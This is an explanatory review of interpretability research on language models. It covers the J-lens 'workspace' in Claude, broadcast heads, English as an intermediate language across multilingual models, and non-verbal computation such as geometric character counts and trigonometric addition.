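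Earlier work unrelated to the J-lens had already found sharp switching. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions where a small change to an activation barely affects the output, separated by boundaries where the output is very sensitive to such changes. The regions emerge during training and become more defined with further training or in larger models. Similar prompts fall into the same region.

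This makes the country result more believable but less specific to the J-space, because the whole stream has these regions. A stable region is a group of nearby activations with similar effects, as the activations for France might be. The popular claim uses "region" differently, to mean an area of the stream set aside for reasoning.

Global workspace theory predicts something like the country result. In the brain, a stimulus that crosses the threshold of awareness sets off a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity called ignition, while a weaker one fades. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, first wrote that nobody had fully demonstrated ignition in the J-space. They proposed showing a model an image at different levels of contrast to see whether J-space content switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually. In a later note, they cited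 the blending experiment as evidence of an all-or-none transition. The image experiment would still be worth doing, because a faint image might never enter the J-space at all, whereas a blend always leaves Claude with some country to settle on.

### How much the J-space holds

The J-space holds about 25 active vectors and never explains more than 10% of the variance beyond a random set. These figures make its capacity look small, but both depend on the lens, and 25 vectors don't necessarily represent 25 ideas.

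Gurnee and colleagues counted ideas more directly by giving Claude lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. At any single layer, only one or two were present.

When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after Claude had read only the first few. The count can exceed 25 because it combines the top 25 words from each layer. When a list changed from animals to colors, color words dominated the readout after a single color, and most of the animals disappeared.

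Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as Claude representing the shared category through many related words. Dehaene and Naccache had similarly suspected that reading the contents out as tokens inflates the figure of 25, which they compare with the three or four items that human working memory is usually estimated to hold. They think the J-space may hold something closer to one "state of mind" than to dozens of separate contents.

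Ordinary word prediction could also explain the results from the animal lists. After a comma in a list of animals, the next word is likely to be another animal, and the J-lens picks out words that the model is disposed to produce now or later. So it should show animals Claude has not read, and stop showing them when the list switches to colors. The lists of unrelated words are better evidence of limited storage, because the earlier words in them are little help in predicting the next one.

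Even a real limit on storage wouldn't imply a separate store. Sparse autoencoders also rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, so having few directions active at a time is a general property of sparse codes.

### Amplification by the next layer

The weights offer a more direct test of the looser standard. In each layer, the block that processes every position separately is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Gurnee and colleagues fed the next layer's MLP a single direction of length 1 and compared the size of its output with the typical size for random directions:

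$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\|\text{MLP}(v)\|}{\text{median}_r \, \|\text{MLP}(r)\|}$$

The median gain for J-lens vectors is near 1 before the workspace layers, rises to about 10 within them, and falls again near the output. It stays near 1 in all layers for the directions that individual neurons in the previous MLP write to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues treat this measure as a first approximation, because an MLP may respond differently to a direction when it is combined with the rest of an activation.

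The gain comes from the weights, but the lens determines which directions are used. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* explains that a J-lens vector is, to first order, the direction that most steeply increases its token's likelihood on average. Later layers probably amplify directions that strongly affect the output.

Suppose a stream has 100 dimensions, and the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10, adds the result back to the stream and ignores the other 99 coordinates. A random direction of length 1 has a first coordinate of about 0.1, so the layer's update has a length of about 1. Now take a random output row, also with a first coordinate of 0.1, and map it back through the layer as the J-lens does. Its first coordinate becomes 1.1, and the others don't change. After rescaling to length 1, the first coordinate is 0.74 and the layer's update has a length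 of 7.4. This update is more than seven times as long as the one for the random direction, even though the row doesn't represent any word.

The tenfold gain in Claude could therefore come largely from the Jacobian. Random output rows mapped back through Claude's own Jacobian would be a fairer baseline than random directions. If they also had a gain of 10, the amplification would not depend on the vocabulary.

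A second comparison avoids part of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues sorted SAE features, which don't come from the vocabulary, by how sharply each one's lens readout peaks on a few tokens. The 1% with the sharpest peaks had the highest gain, while the bottom half stayed near the baseline. Sharpness doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so the sorting doesn't just select the most influential features. In the early workspace layers, the top 1% had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that some SAE features are closer than single-token vectors to the directions Claude uses.

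### Heads that relay words

A layer can amplify a word only at the position where the word's direction is present. The model needs attention to carry that direction to later positions, and attention is made up of many parallel units called heads. Each head has a matrix $W_{OV}$ that determines what it writes at a later position when it reads a given vector at an earlier one.

Gurnee and colleagues scored each head in the workspace layers on how strongly it passes on J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and on whether each vector comes out closest to itself, so that "spider" comes out as "spider" and not as "ant". They subtracted the head's score on random directions from the second measure, so a head that copies everything gets no credit for it. The top 1% of heads on the two measures combined are the "broadcast heads".

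They then selected the best heads in the same way for several other sets of directions. One was a copy of the J-lens vectors turned by a single random rotation, which keeps all the lengths and angles within the set but changes how the vectors line up with the weights. The heads chosen for the real vectors clearly outscored those chosen for the rotated copy and for the MLP neurons' output directions, on both measures. Among SAE features, those with the sharpest lens readouts had the best heads.

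The rotation shows that the shape of the set can't explain the result, but it doesn't fully remove the lens's influence. The average Jacobian includes effects on later positions, which travel through attention, so J-lens vectors should pass strongly through some heads by construction. It is less obvious why they should also remain identifiable afterward.

Removing the heads provides a test of what they do. Gurnee and colleagues set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero at every position, and did the same to equally many random heads from the same layers:

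| What they measured | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that remained, at the most affected middle layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Reports of an injected concept (0.54 before removal) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

The drop from 0.54 to 0.09 is the most convincing of these results. The researchers inject the concept while Claude reads the user's question, so attention has to carry it to the answer. A small group of heads, chosen from their weights alone, is necessary for most of this transfer, while random heads are not. But about two thirds of the top lens words remain, so other heads or local processing must supply much of what the lens shows. The test also doesn't show that these heads carry only word-like information.

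### Testing words as features

If the model computes with word directions individually, it should respond differently to "spider" than to an arbitrary blend of "spider" and "red". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) devised a test of this kind in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. Under superposition, each active concept also produces small components along the directions of other concepts. In theory, a network that computes with such concepts has to suppress these components while remaining sensitive to the concepts that are actually active.

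They turn an activation gradually toward a chosen direction, without changing its length, and record the angle at which the later layers' response passes a threshold. They repeat this for a second direction and for blends of the two. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of each direction in a blend, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the amounts needed when each acts alone, the blends that just reach the threshold satisfy

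$$\left(\frac{x_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{x_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1$$

After adjusting for the two directions' separate sensitivities, an even blend needs the same overall push as either direction alone when $p = 2$. It needs about 5% more when $p = 2.3$, and the extra push approaches 41% as $p$ grows without limit. A value above 2 therefore means that the model responds more strongly to a push along either direction alone than to an equal push along a blend of them.

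In Gemma 2 9B, they found:

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Highly active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variance in the activations | 2.03 | 1.97 |
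| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The result for contrasts held in five other models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that a value above 2 doesn't prove a direction is a feature, because in preliminary work they also found high values for directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. The model might also be pulling unusual activations back toward familiar ones without correcting each feature separately.

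At Neel Nanda's suggestion, the two researchers applied the test to J-lens vectors in Qwen 3.6 27B, and Ferreira da Silva described the result in a short LessWrong post. They used 100 pairs of Chinese words at layer 36 of 64, inside the workspace band. Contrasts between prompts showed the expected preference for pure directions in this model, but the J-lens vectors did not. The researchers concluded that J-lens vectors don't appear to line up with the model's features. This lowered their trust in both the J-lens and their own test, since the J-lens seems to work well otherwise.

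A poor match between J-lens vectors and the true features could produce this result even if the model has a feature for each word. In a small network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions. Tilting the directions until their cosine with the true ones was about 0.8 lowered $p$ to between 2.3 and 2.6, and further tilting brought it toward 2. Nanda expects J-lens vectors to be noisy approximations, so they may be too inaccurate for the test to detect anything.

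The overlap between the English word directions may matter more for the other measurements. The test requires nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine below 0.1, but only one pair of English words met that limit, so the researchers relaxed it to 0.25 for English. They don't know why the overlap was so high. The English vectors may share a large common component. If Claude's vectors do too, some of the tenfold gain could come from that component rather than from "spider" or "France" in particular. The rotated copy couldn't rule this out for the heads either, because the rotation moves the common component along with everything else.

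### A region or a set of directions

The amplification in Claude and the negative result in Qwen could both be right. The perturbation test adjusts for how sensitive the model is to each direction, so it measures only whether single words have an advantage over blends. A layer that amplified a broad range of directions evenly would give every word in that range a high gain without favouring any of them over a blend. A head that copied the same range unchanged would also copy "spider" as "spider". In Claude, the broadcast heads are concentrated in the first half of the workspace layers, where the J-lens vectors occupy fewer dimensions than in later workspace layers. This fits the explanation, but the results come from different models and may simply conflict.

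If the explanation is correct, the weights favour a broad range of directions that the J-lens vectors roughly cover. This range would have no clear edge, and individual words might have no special status within it. That would weakly meet the looser standard for a separate place, but it would fall well short of a distinct region with reasoning inside it and everything else outside.

Dehaene and Naccache also reject such a physical division in the model. Their theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons, which have long connections and are denser in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The J-space has no dedicated units because it shares them with the rest of the model's processing. They don't think this prevents it from functioning as a workspace, so evidence that a model has a workspace isn't necessarily evidence that the workspace is physically separate.

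In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts the "cognitive space" but not every structural detail that Gurnee and colleagues report. He suspects that some of the evidence has other explanations or won't carry over to other models.

The lens has a built-in bias toward directions that affect the output, which could explain the late layer boundary and perhaps much of the tenfold gain. This bias can't explain the boundary in the blending experiment, which doesn't use the lens, and it doesn't easily explain why removing the broadcast heads stops most reports of an injected concept. But the blending result concerns the whole activation, so the evidence that the model treats word directions specially comes mainly from the heads and from the SAE features that the MLPs amplify.

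## Whether the middle layers work in English, in every language or in none

In most of the experiments so far, "spider" is both a concept and an English word, so when it appears in the middle layers, we can't tell whether the model is using the concept or the word. Prompts in other languages can separate the two. If the prompt is in French and the answer has to be in Chinese, the model has no obvious need for an English word in between.

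### English between French and Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and leaves the translation blank. The correct next token is 花. The researchers chose Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens, so they could read each word's probability directly from the logit lens. They avoided the tuned lens because it would have hidden any English in the intermediate layers.

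At the last position of these prompts, Llama 2 70B went through three phases:

| Layers | Logit lens readout | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Spread almost evenly over all 32,000 tokens | None |
| 41–70 | Concentrated on a few tokens | English ("flower") |
| 71–80 | Concentrated on a few tokens | Chinese (花) |

The pattern was similar when the model had to fill in a missing word from a description, and when the output language was German, French or Russian. The exception was a task in which the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, where Chinese rose alongside English or ahead of it. The researchers suspect the tokenizer is the cause, because all their Chinese test words had their own token, while only 13% of the Russian ones did. English may stand out partly because many words in other languages have no token of their own for a lens to show.

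### Why they proposed a concept space

It would be natural to conclude that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues argue against this using a measure they call token energy, which compares an activation $h$ with the unembedding rows $u_t$:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_{t} \, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{t,t'} \, \cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}$$

The numerator measures how closely the activation lines up with the tokens on average, and the denominator measures how closely the tokens line up with one another. A typical token's own row therefore has an energy of about 100%. The energy of activations in Llama 2 70B was around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the readout switched to Chinese.

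If the model had chosen the English word before translating it, we might expect a similar rise when English took over at layer 41, but there was none. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers instead represent a concept, along with information about the context and the target language. On this account, heavy training on English has biased the model's concepts toward English, so English tokens score highest because they lie closer to the concept than their translations do.

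Token energy is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The model could hold the English word together with a lot of other information and discard the rest only in the last layers, which would also keep the energy low until then. The energy also can't be read as the share of the activation that lies in the space spanned by the tokens, because the unembedding rows span all 8,192 dimensions of the stream. Suppose four tokens lie in a plane, three at $(1, 0)$ and one at $(0, 1)$. An activation of $(0, 1)$ matches the fourth token exactly, but its energy is only 63% because most of the vocabulary points elsewhere. Low energy in the middle layers means that activations align poorly with the directions where tokens cluster, but they could still contain a great deal that words can express.

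### Copying a concept into another translation

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, went beyond readouts with activation patching, which copies an activation from one forward pass into another. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the other to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts like these, the answer depended on the layer:

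| Layer of the copy | What the second prompt produces |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as it would without the copy |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the model's middle layers, copying the last position's activation from one prompt to another changes the language of the answer but not the concept. By these layers, the last position already encodes which language to answer in, but not what to say.

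This could still happen if the model had a separate "book" for each language and a separate route for translating between each pair. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations at the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts, then put the average in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If the five concepts were language-specific, blending them should have made the translation worse. Instead, the model was more likely to give the Chinese word for "book" than when the activation came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit doesn't come just from averaging more examples. The same improvement appeared in several other models, including Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

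One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, which might explain some of the improvement. Another experiment avoids this problem by averaging activations from source prompts that contained no English and inserting them into a prompt that asks for a definition in English. The model's definitions were slightly closer to the reference definitions than when it worked from one language.

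Dumas and colleagues conclude that the concepts are language-agnostic. Their results are strong evidence that languages share a representation. But a model that turned every word into English would also pass the averaging test, because averaging five copies of the English "book" still gives the English "book".

### Whether English has a special role

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested whether a model's representations are language-neutral or English by comparing how well steering vectors from different languages control the same output. To make a model write about animals, for instance, they took the difference between its activations on sentences that contain the word "animal" and on other sentences, and added that difference to its activations while it was writing. They used 72 target words, each with ten prompts in each of five languages.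 English vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. The researchers argue that vectors from all languages should have worked about equally well if the representation were universal.

This is better evidence for an English bias than a readout is, because it doesn't depend on which token ranks first. But the English vectors could also be better measurements of a language-neutral concept. Models are usually trained on far more English, so their activations on English sentences may contain less noise, and a noisier vector steers less well even if it points at the same concept on average.

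A second experiment found a smaller advantage for English. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, steered Llama 3 toward positive or negative continuations of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They used the difference between "Good" and "Bad", or between their equivalents in the text's language. The English words worked about as well as the Spanish and Chinese ones. This may be because sentiment is a coarser target than a particular word.

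Schut and colleagues also found that English appears mainly for words that carry content. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin and checked whether the logit lens showed the English equivalent of each word. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English versions of "du" or "le". This suggests that the model did not compose a full English sentence and then translate it, since that should have required the small words too. In Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, so training on more languages may reduce a model's use of English, although the models also differ in size and design.

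Schut and colleagues suggest that the two sets of studies may be measuring different things, in which case both sets of results could be correct. A model could encode a language-neutral concept without using it to generate text, or it could behave differently when a prompt has one correct next token than when it allows many.

### Models trained on more Chinese

If the middle layers favor English because of the training data, a model trained mainly on Chinese should favor Chinese. Wu and colleagues found this in Baichuan 2. Given English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens, and only the layers near the output were closer to English ones. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed the reverse pattern on Chinese text.

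The multilingual model BLOOM had no dominant language in its middle layers, and the tokens closest to its activations there were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, BLOOM's activations for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. *LinguaMap (2026)* reports similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 between languages in the middle of BLOOM. BLOOM therefore seems to have a shared representation that doesn't look like any language. However, the logit lens is known to fail on BLOOM, so the symbols could be a fault of the lens.

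More recent results for Qwen are less clear-cut. Its developer is Chinese, but English still dominates the readouts. *LinguaMap* finds that in Qwen3-32B, English leads early whatever the input language, and the target language rises only after layer 55. In the 8B model, Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all stay weak through the middle layers. These comparisons don't establish how Chinese would compare with English in the same layers.

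*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B on school maths problems in eleven languages, and both did at least as well when they wrote their reasoning in Chinese as when they wrote it in English. So the language that suits a model's written reasoning doesn't have to be the one that dominates its readouts. Neel Nanda suspects that Chinese models use a mix of Chinese and English internally, which fits his team's finding that Qwen's J-lens readouts on English verse contained Chinese tokens for "what does it mean".

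*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes an English-centered pathway in R1-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen trained to reason. Its evidence is that activations for widely used languages resemble those for English more than activations for rarer languages do. But the paper compares the other languages only with English. French and German might be just as close to Chinese as to English, in which case the pathway would have no particular center. To show that English is the center, the researchers would need to compare every pair of languages.

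### Shared steps

Translation tasks mostly test whether languages share concepts, but a model might use the same concepts in every language and still reason separately in each. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison's summary of that work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that the model used similar circuits when given the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that the languages share some reasoning steps as well as concepts.

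Measuring how much they share is difficult. In *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee counted the features active in both versions of the translated texts as a fraction of those active in either. This overlap rose as the texts got longer. One explanation they consider is that spurious activations dominate the score. If many features have a small chance of firing by accident on each token, two long texts will share more of them than two short ones, whatever the texts mean. A high overlap on long passages is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning.

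*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that editing a small set of features in the final layers changed a model's output language. This supports the idea that a model uses representations shared across languages for most of its computation and chooses a language late. It is also compatible with Dumas and colleagues' result, because a model can encode the target language in the middle layers and convert the concept into a word of that language only near the end.

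Languages don't share everything, though. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a multi-step factual question in English but fail on the same question in another language. The model could fail while reading the question, reasoning or producing the answer. A small result from Wendler and colleagues hints that it sometimes fails while producing the answer. On fill-in-the-blank questions in Estonian, the probability Llama 2 7B gave to the right Estonian word was slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the logit lens readout was in English, but zero after the last layer.

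### Swapping English words to change a Chinese answer

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported an experiment that edited English word directions directly. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and Claude answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", Claude answered 长 ("long").

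The swap shows that Claude's Chinese answer depends on something that lies along English word directions. It doesn't show that Claude thought of the English word first. Nanda cautions that the vectors for a word and its translation are probably similar, and may differ mainly by a component for the language. If so, we could write the four vectors as a concept part plus a language part:

$$v_{\text{big}} = b + e, \quad v_{大} = b + z, \quad v_{\text{long}} = l + e, \quad v_{长} = l + z$$

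Here $b$ and $l$ are the concepts "big" and "long", $e$ is the English part and $z$ is the Chinese part. A swap moves the activation along the difference between two vectors, and the language part cancels out of that difference:

$$v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}} = l - b = v_{长} - v_{大}$$

In this idealized case, swapping the English words moves the activation in the same direction as swapping the Chinese ones. A useful control would be to make the Chinese swap in the same layers. If only the English swap worked, the evidence for an English intermediate would be much stronger.

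The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude in some sense thinks in English and separately represents the language it has to translate into. A language-neutral concept with a separate language label would fit these observations equally well. The label doesn't control everything about the output, since swapping "Spanish" for "French" doesn't stop Claude from continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish.

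Nanda also cautions that vectors for English tokens may be a bit longer because English is more common, and a token's score depends on its vector's length as well as its direction. In Llama 2 70B, these vectors, the rows of the unembedding matrix, have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose an English row is one standard deviation above the average, at 1.75, and a Chinese row is one below it, at 1.29. If an activation has a cosine of 0.16 with the English row and 0.20 with the Chinese row, their scores are proportional to 0.280 and 0.258. English then ranks first even though the activation points more toward Chinese.

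The same effect could make Chinese rank first in Baichuan 2 if its Chinese rows are longer, so the reversal doesn't rule out this explanation. The explanation applies less to the steering experiments, because Schut and colleagues built their vectors from activations, not unembedding rows. Nanda still thinks the Anthropic results suggest, overall, that Claude represents things in English by default.

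### A shared concept can still be word-like

A representation that doesn't belong to any one language may still encode a meaning that words express. "Flower", "fleur" and 花 are different words with much the same meaning, and a vector for that meaning would be language-neutral but still linguistic.

It could also lie mostly inside the J-space. Suppose the language parts of the word vectors are as long as the concept part, and perpendicular to it and to one another. One word vector then captures half of the squared length of a pure concept vector. A combination of $n$ translations captures

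$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

so three translations capture 75% and five capture 83%. The J-space allows combinations of about 25 words, so it has room for a neutral concept written as a mixture of translations. A lens readout of such a concept would show the same word in several languages, much as "big" appeared next to 大 in Claude's readout.

The concepts in these experiments were also easy to put into words. Wendler and colleagues chose mostly nouns with one-word translations. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only very simple concepts and left out ones like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. An experiment that starts from translatable words can't find a concept that no language has a word for.

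Inputs other than ordinary text are a harder test. After a comma in a Python list, Llama 2's middle layers were often close to "and", which might come next in an English sentence, although the code needs another value. Wu and colleagues then added the difference between the unembedding rows for "start" and "end" to an activation. This made Llama 2 write the form of a Python function that takes a start value as well as an end value in up to 67% of 159 cases.

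For sums such as "4=1+", researchers added a vector derived from English number words to push the next number down from three to two. In more than 90% of cases at the most effective strength, Llama wrote "2" and then "+1", which made the sum correct. The model must have used the changed number in its later arithmetic.

They also tested LLaVA, which takes images as well as text. When it processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the closest token in the whole vocabulary was the correct color word more than 20% of the time in some middle layers. We would expect this result if, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, the need to produce text shapes the internal format. But developers commonly build such models on top of one already trained on text, so the word-like format may have been there before the model saw any images. The closest token also usually wasn't the color word, so the result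 leaves most of the image representations unexplained.

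## Computation that the word directions miss

Ordinary text, like images, produces activity that word directions don't explain. The best evidence that some of this activity helps the model perform tasks comes from two experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In each, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude several tasks that depend on the same fact about a passage, then edited the directions for the words that name this fact.

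### Continuing in Spanish without "Spanish"

The first experiment used eight short passages, none of which says what language it is in. Claude had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changes language partway through. The researchers then swapped the direction for the true language with the direction for another one at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the answers were:

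| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (a French sentence is inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, reports and inferences followed the swap on almost every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks, so a word can be readable in the activations without affecting what the model does.

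Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic, by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention, and the others flexible. But they made the swap only at the question tokens. Claude could still attend to every Spanish word in the passage, which gave it plenty of evidence about the language without the label. The inserted French sentence also differed from the sentences around it. Swapping at the passage tokens as well would better test whether Claude needs "Spanish" to continue in Spanish.

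### Breaking lines without a number

The second experiment was the line-breaking test, which used eleven passages. Claude broke lines at about the right column with no number in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was in one passage, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, Claude answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never wrote one.

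The researchers then replaced the directions for the numbers 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69. Claude's count changed from 46 to 65, and its first letter changed from "F" to "S", but the line break stayed where it was.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the readout contained no numbers while Claude was continuing the passage, so the swap had very little to exchange. Claude's correct line breaks are stronger evidence, because Claude must have kept track of line length in some form that the lens didn't show.

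### A count stored as a position on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had already studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the model's activations at positions with the same number of characters since the last line break. The averages for successive counts trace a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the stream. Counts of 40 and 41 are close together on this curve, while 40 and 80 are far apart.

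The curve is a compromise between two simpler codes. Giving each count its own direction would make the counts easy to tell apart but would use many of the stream's dimensions. A straight line would need only one dimension, but neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish unless the line were very long.

The model also has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Some attention heads do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. To see how this works, suppose that both quantities lie on a circle, with two degrees per character. A count of 40 is then at 80 degrees and a width of 46 is at 92 degrees. If a head rotates the count by a fixed angle $\varphi$, its attention score is proportional to

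$$\cos(\theta_{\text{count}} + \varphi - \theta_{\text{width}})$$

With $\varphi$ set to 12 degrees, the score is highest when six characters are left. Several heads with different angles can together estimate the remaining space. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the next word, and the model breaks the line if the word won't fit.

None of these steps requires the word "forty". The curve also helps explain the J-lens readout when Claude does count in words. In another test, researchers asked Claude to silently count the characters in each line, and after a 40-character line the readout contained "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". We would expect this mix of numbers if later layers were converting a position on a curve into number words, because nearby positions would activate many of the same words.

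The shape of the curve is only approximately known, and its exact role is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model's character counts with an idealised helix, a circle stretched along an axis as the count increases. The helix fits fairly well for counts from 20 to 150, with an $R^2$ of 0.69, but the $R^2$ drops to 0.18 when the range extends to 300.

Deleting the helix's directions at layer 5 had little effect on line-breaking within the normal range, but it increased the errors at larger widths. The model may therefore have other copies of the count, or recompute it in later layers. A closer fit to the helix doesn't necessarily improve the counting. A small add-on to the model, trained to make its counts match the helix more closely, raised the fit from 0.69 to 0.93, but the line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for an add-on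 trained on the task itself.

### Adding numbers by rotating them

Numbers in arithmetic have a similar structure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that several open models represent a number $n$ using its size together with its position on several circles:

$$n \mapsto \left(n,\; \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

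The circle for each period $T$ represents different information about a number. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, because 7, 17 and 27 all fall at the same point on it. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

Numbers coded this way can be added by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same point as 180 degrees, the position of 5. So the last digit of 7 + 8 is 5, and the other components supply the rest of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that the models add numbers in roughly this way.

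Gurnee and colleagues found related patterns when they used the J-lens to examine individual features in Claude's MLPs. One feature responds when two numbers add up to a number ending in 95. Its input side picks out numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are near 95. Only numbers ending in 95 belong to both groups, and the feature's output side raises the scores of those numbers and lowers the scores of competing numbers.

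"Ends in 5" describes a tenth of all whole numbers, so no single number word corresponds to it. The J-lens can still show it as a regular pattern of stripes across a thousand number tokens. A researcher who looked only at the top few words would see a handful of seemingly arbitrary numbers and could miss the pattern, even though the lens's output contains it.

The researchers also traced how J-lens vectors at one layer affect those at later layers as the model calculates "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7". The number 21 appeared already computed, with some input from "seventeen" and from the remainder at the token "17", but none from 4. They conclude that the model does the first addition outside the J-space and then writes the result into it.

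In general, most of the influence on the output in these diagrams passes through the remainder. The remainder also includes any errors in the approximation in words, so this doesn't mean that most of the computation is wordless. But the arithmetic example suggests that a model can reach word-like results, such as 21 and 42, each through steps that aren't word-like.

These codes could also explain why swapping number words failed in all 48 trials on general questions about numbers. If the model reads a number from several circles, swapping two number tokens may change only some of the components it uses. This is a guess, because nobody has retried the failed swaps using the circles.

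### Activity that hardly changes the word scores

Some directions have little direct effect on the scores that the unembedding gives to tokens. Nicola Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) examined the directions where this effect is weakest in Llama 2. They carry signals that attention heads use to put most of their attention on the first token when the other tokens hold no useful information for them. Removing these signals makes the model's predictions worse.

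*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes another use for directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. Certain neurons write strongly to these directions. This lengthens the final vector, so the normalisation step shrinks everything else in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the readable part of the final vector has a length of 5 and the top token scores 2.6 higher than the only other candidate. The top token's probability is then 93%. A neuron now adds a component of length 12 at right angles to the readable part. The vector's length rises to 13, so normalisation shrinks the lead to $2.6 \times 5/13 = 1$. The top token still ranks first, but its probability falls to 73%.

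Both cases show that non-verbal activity can be useful without being a thought about the subject of the text. Later work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that such activity is common. Gurnee and colleagues passed about a million SAE features from one layer of Claude through the J-lens and measured how sharply each feature's scores peaked on a few tokens. Most had no clear peak. Excluding features that simply predict the next token, no more than about 15% had a clear peak in any layer.

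The features without clear peaks mostly track details of syntax and layout. One responds to the loop variable in code that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third to section headers in academic papers. It makes sense for a model to track these details, but there is no obvious reason for it to have words for them.

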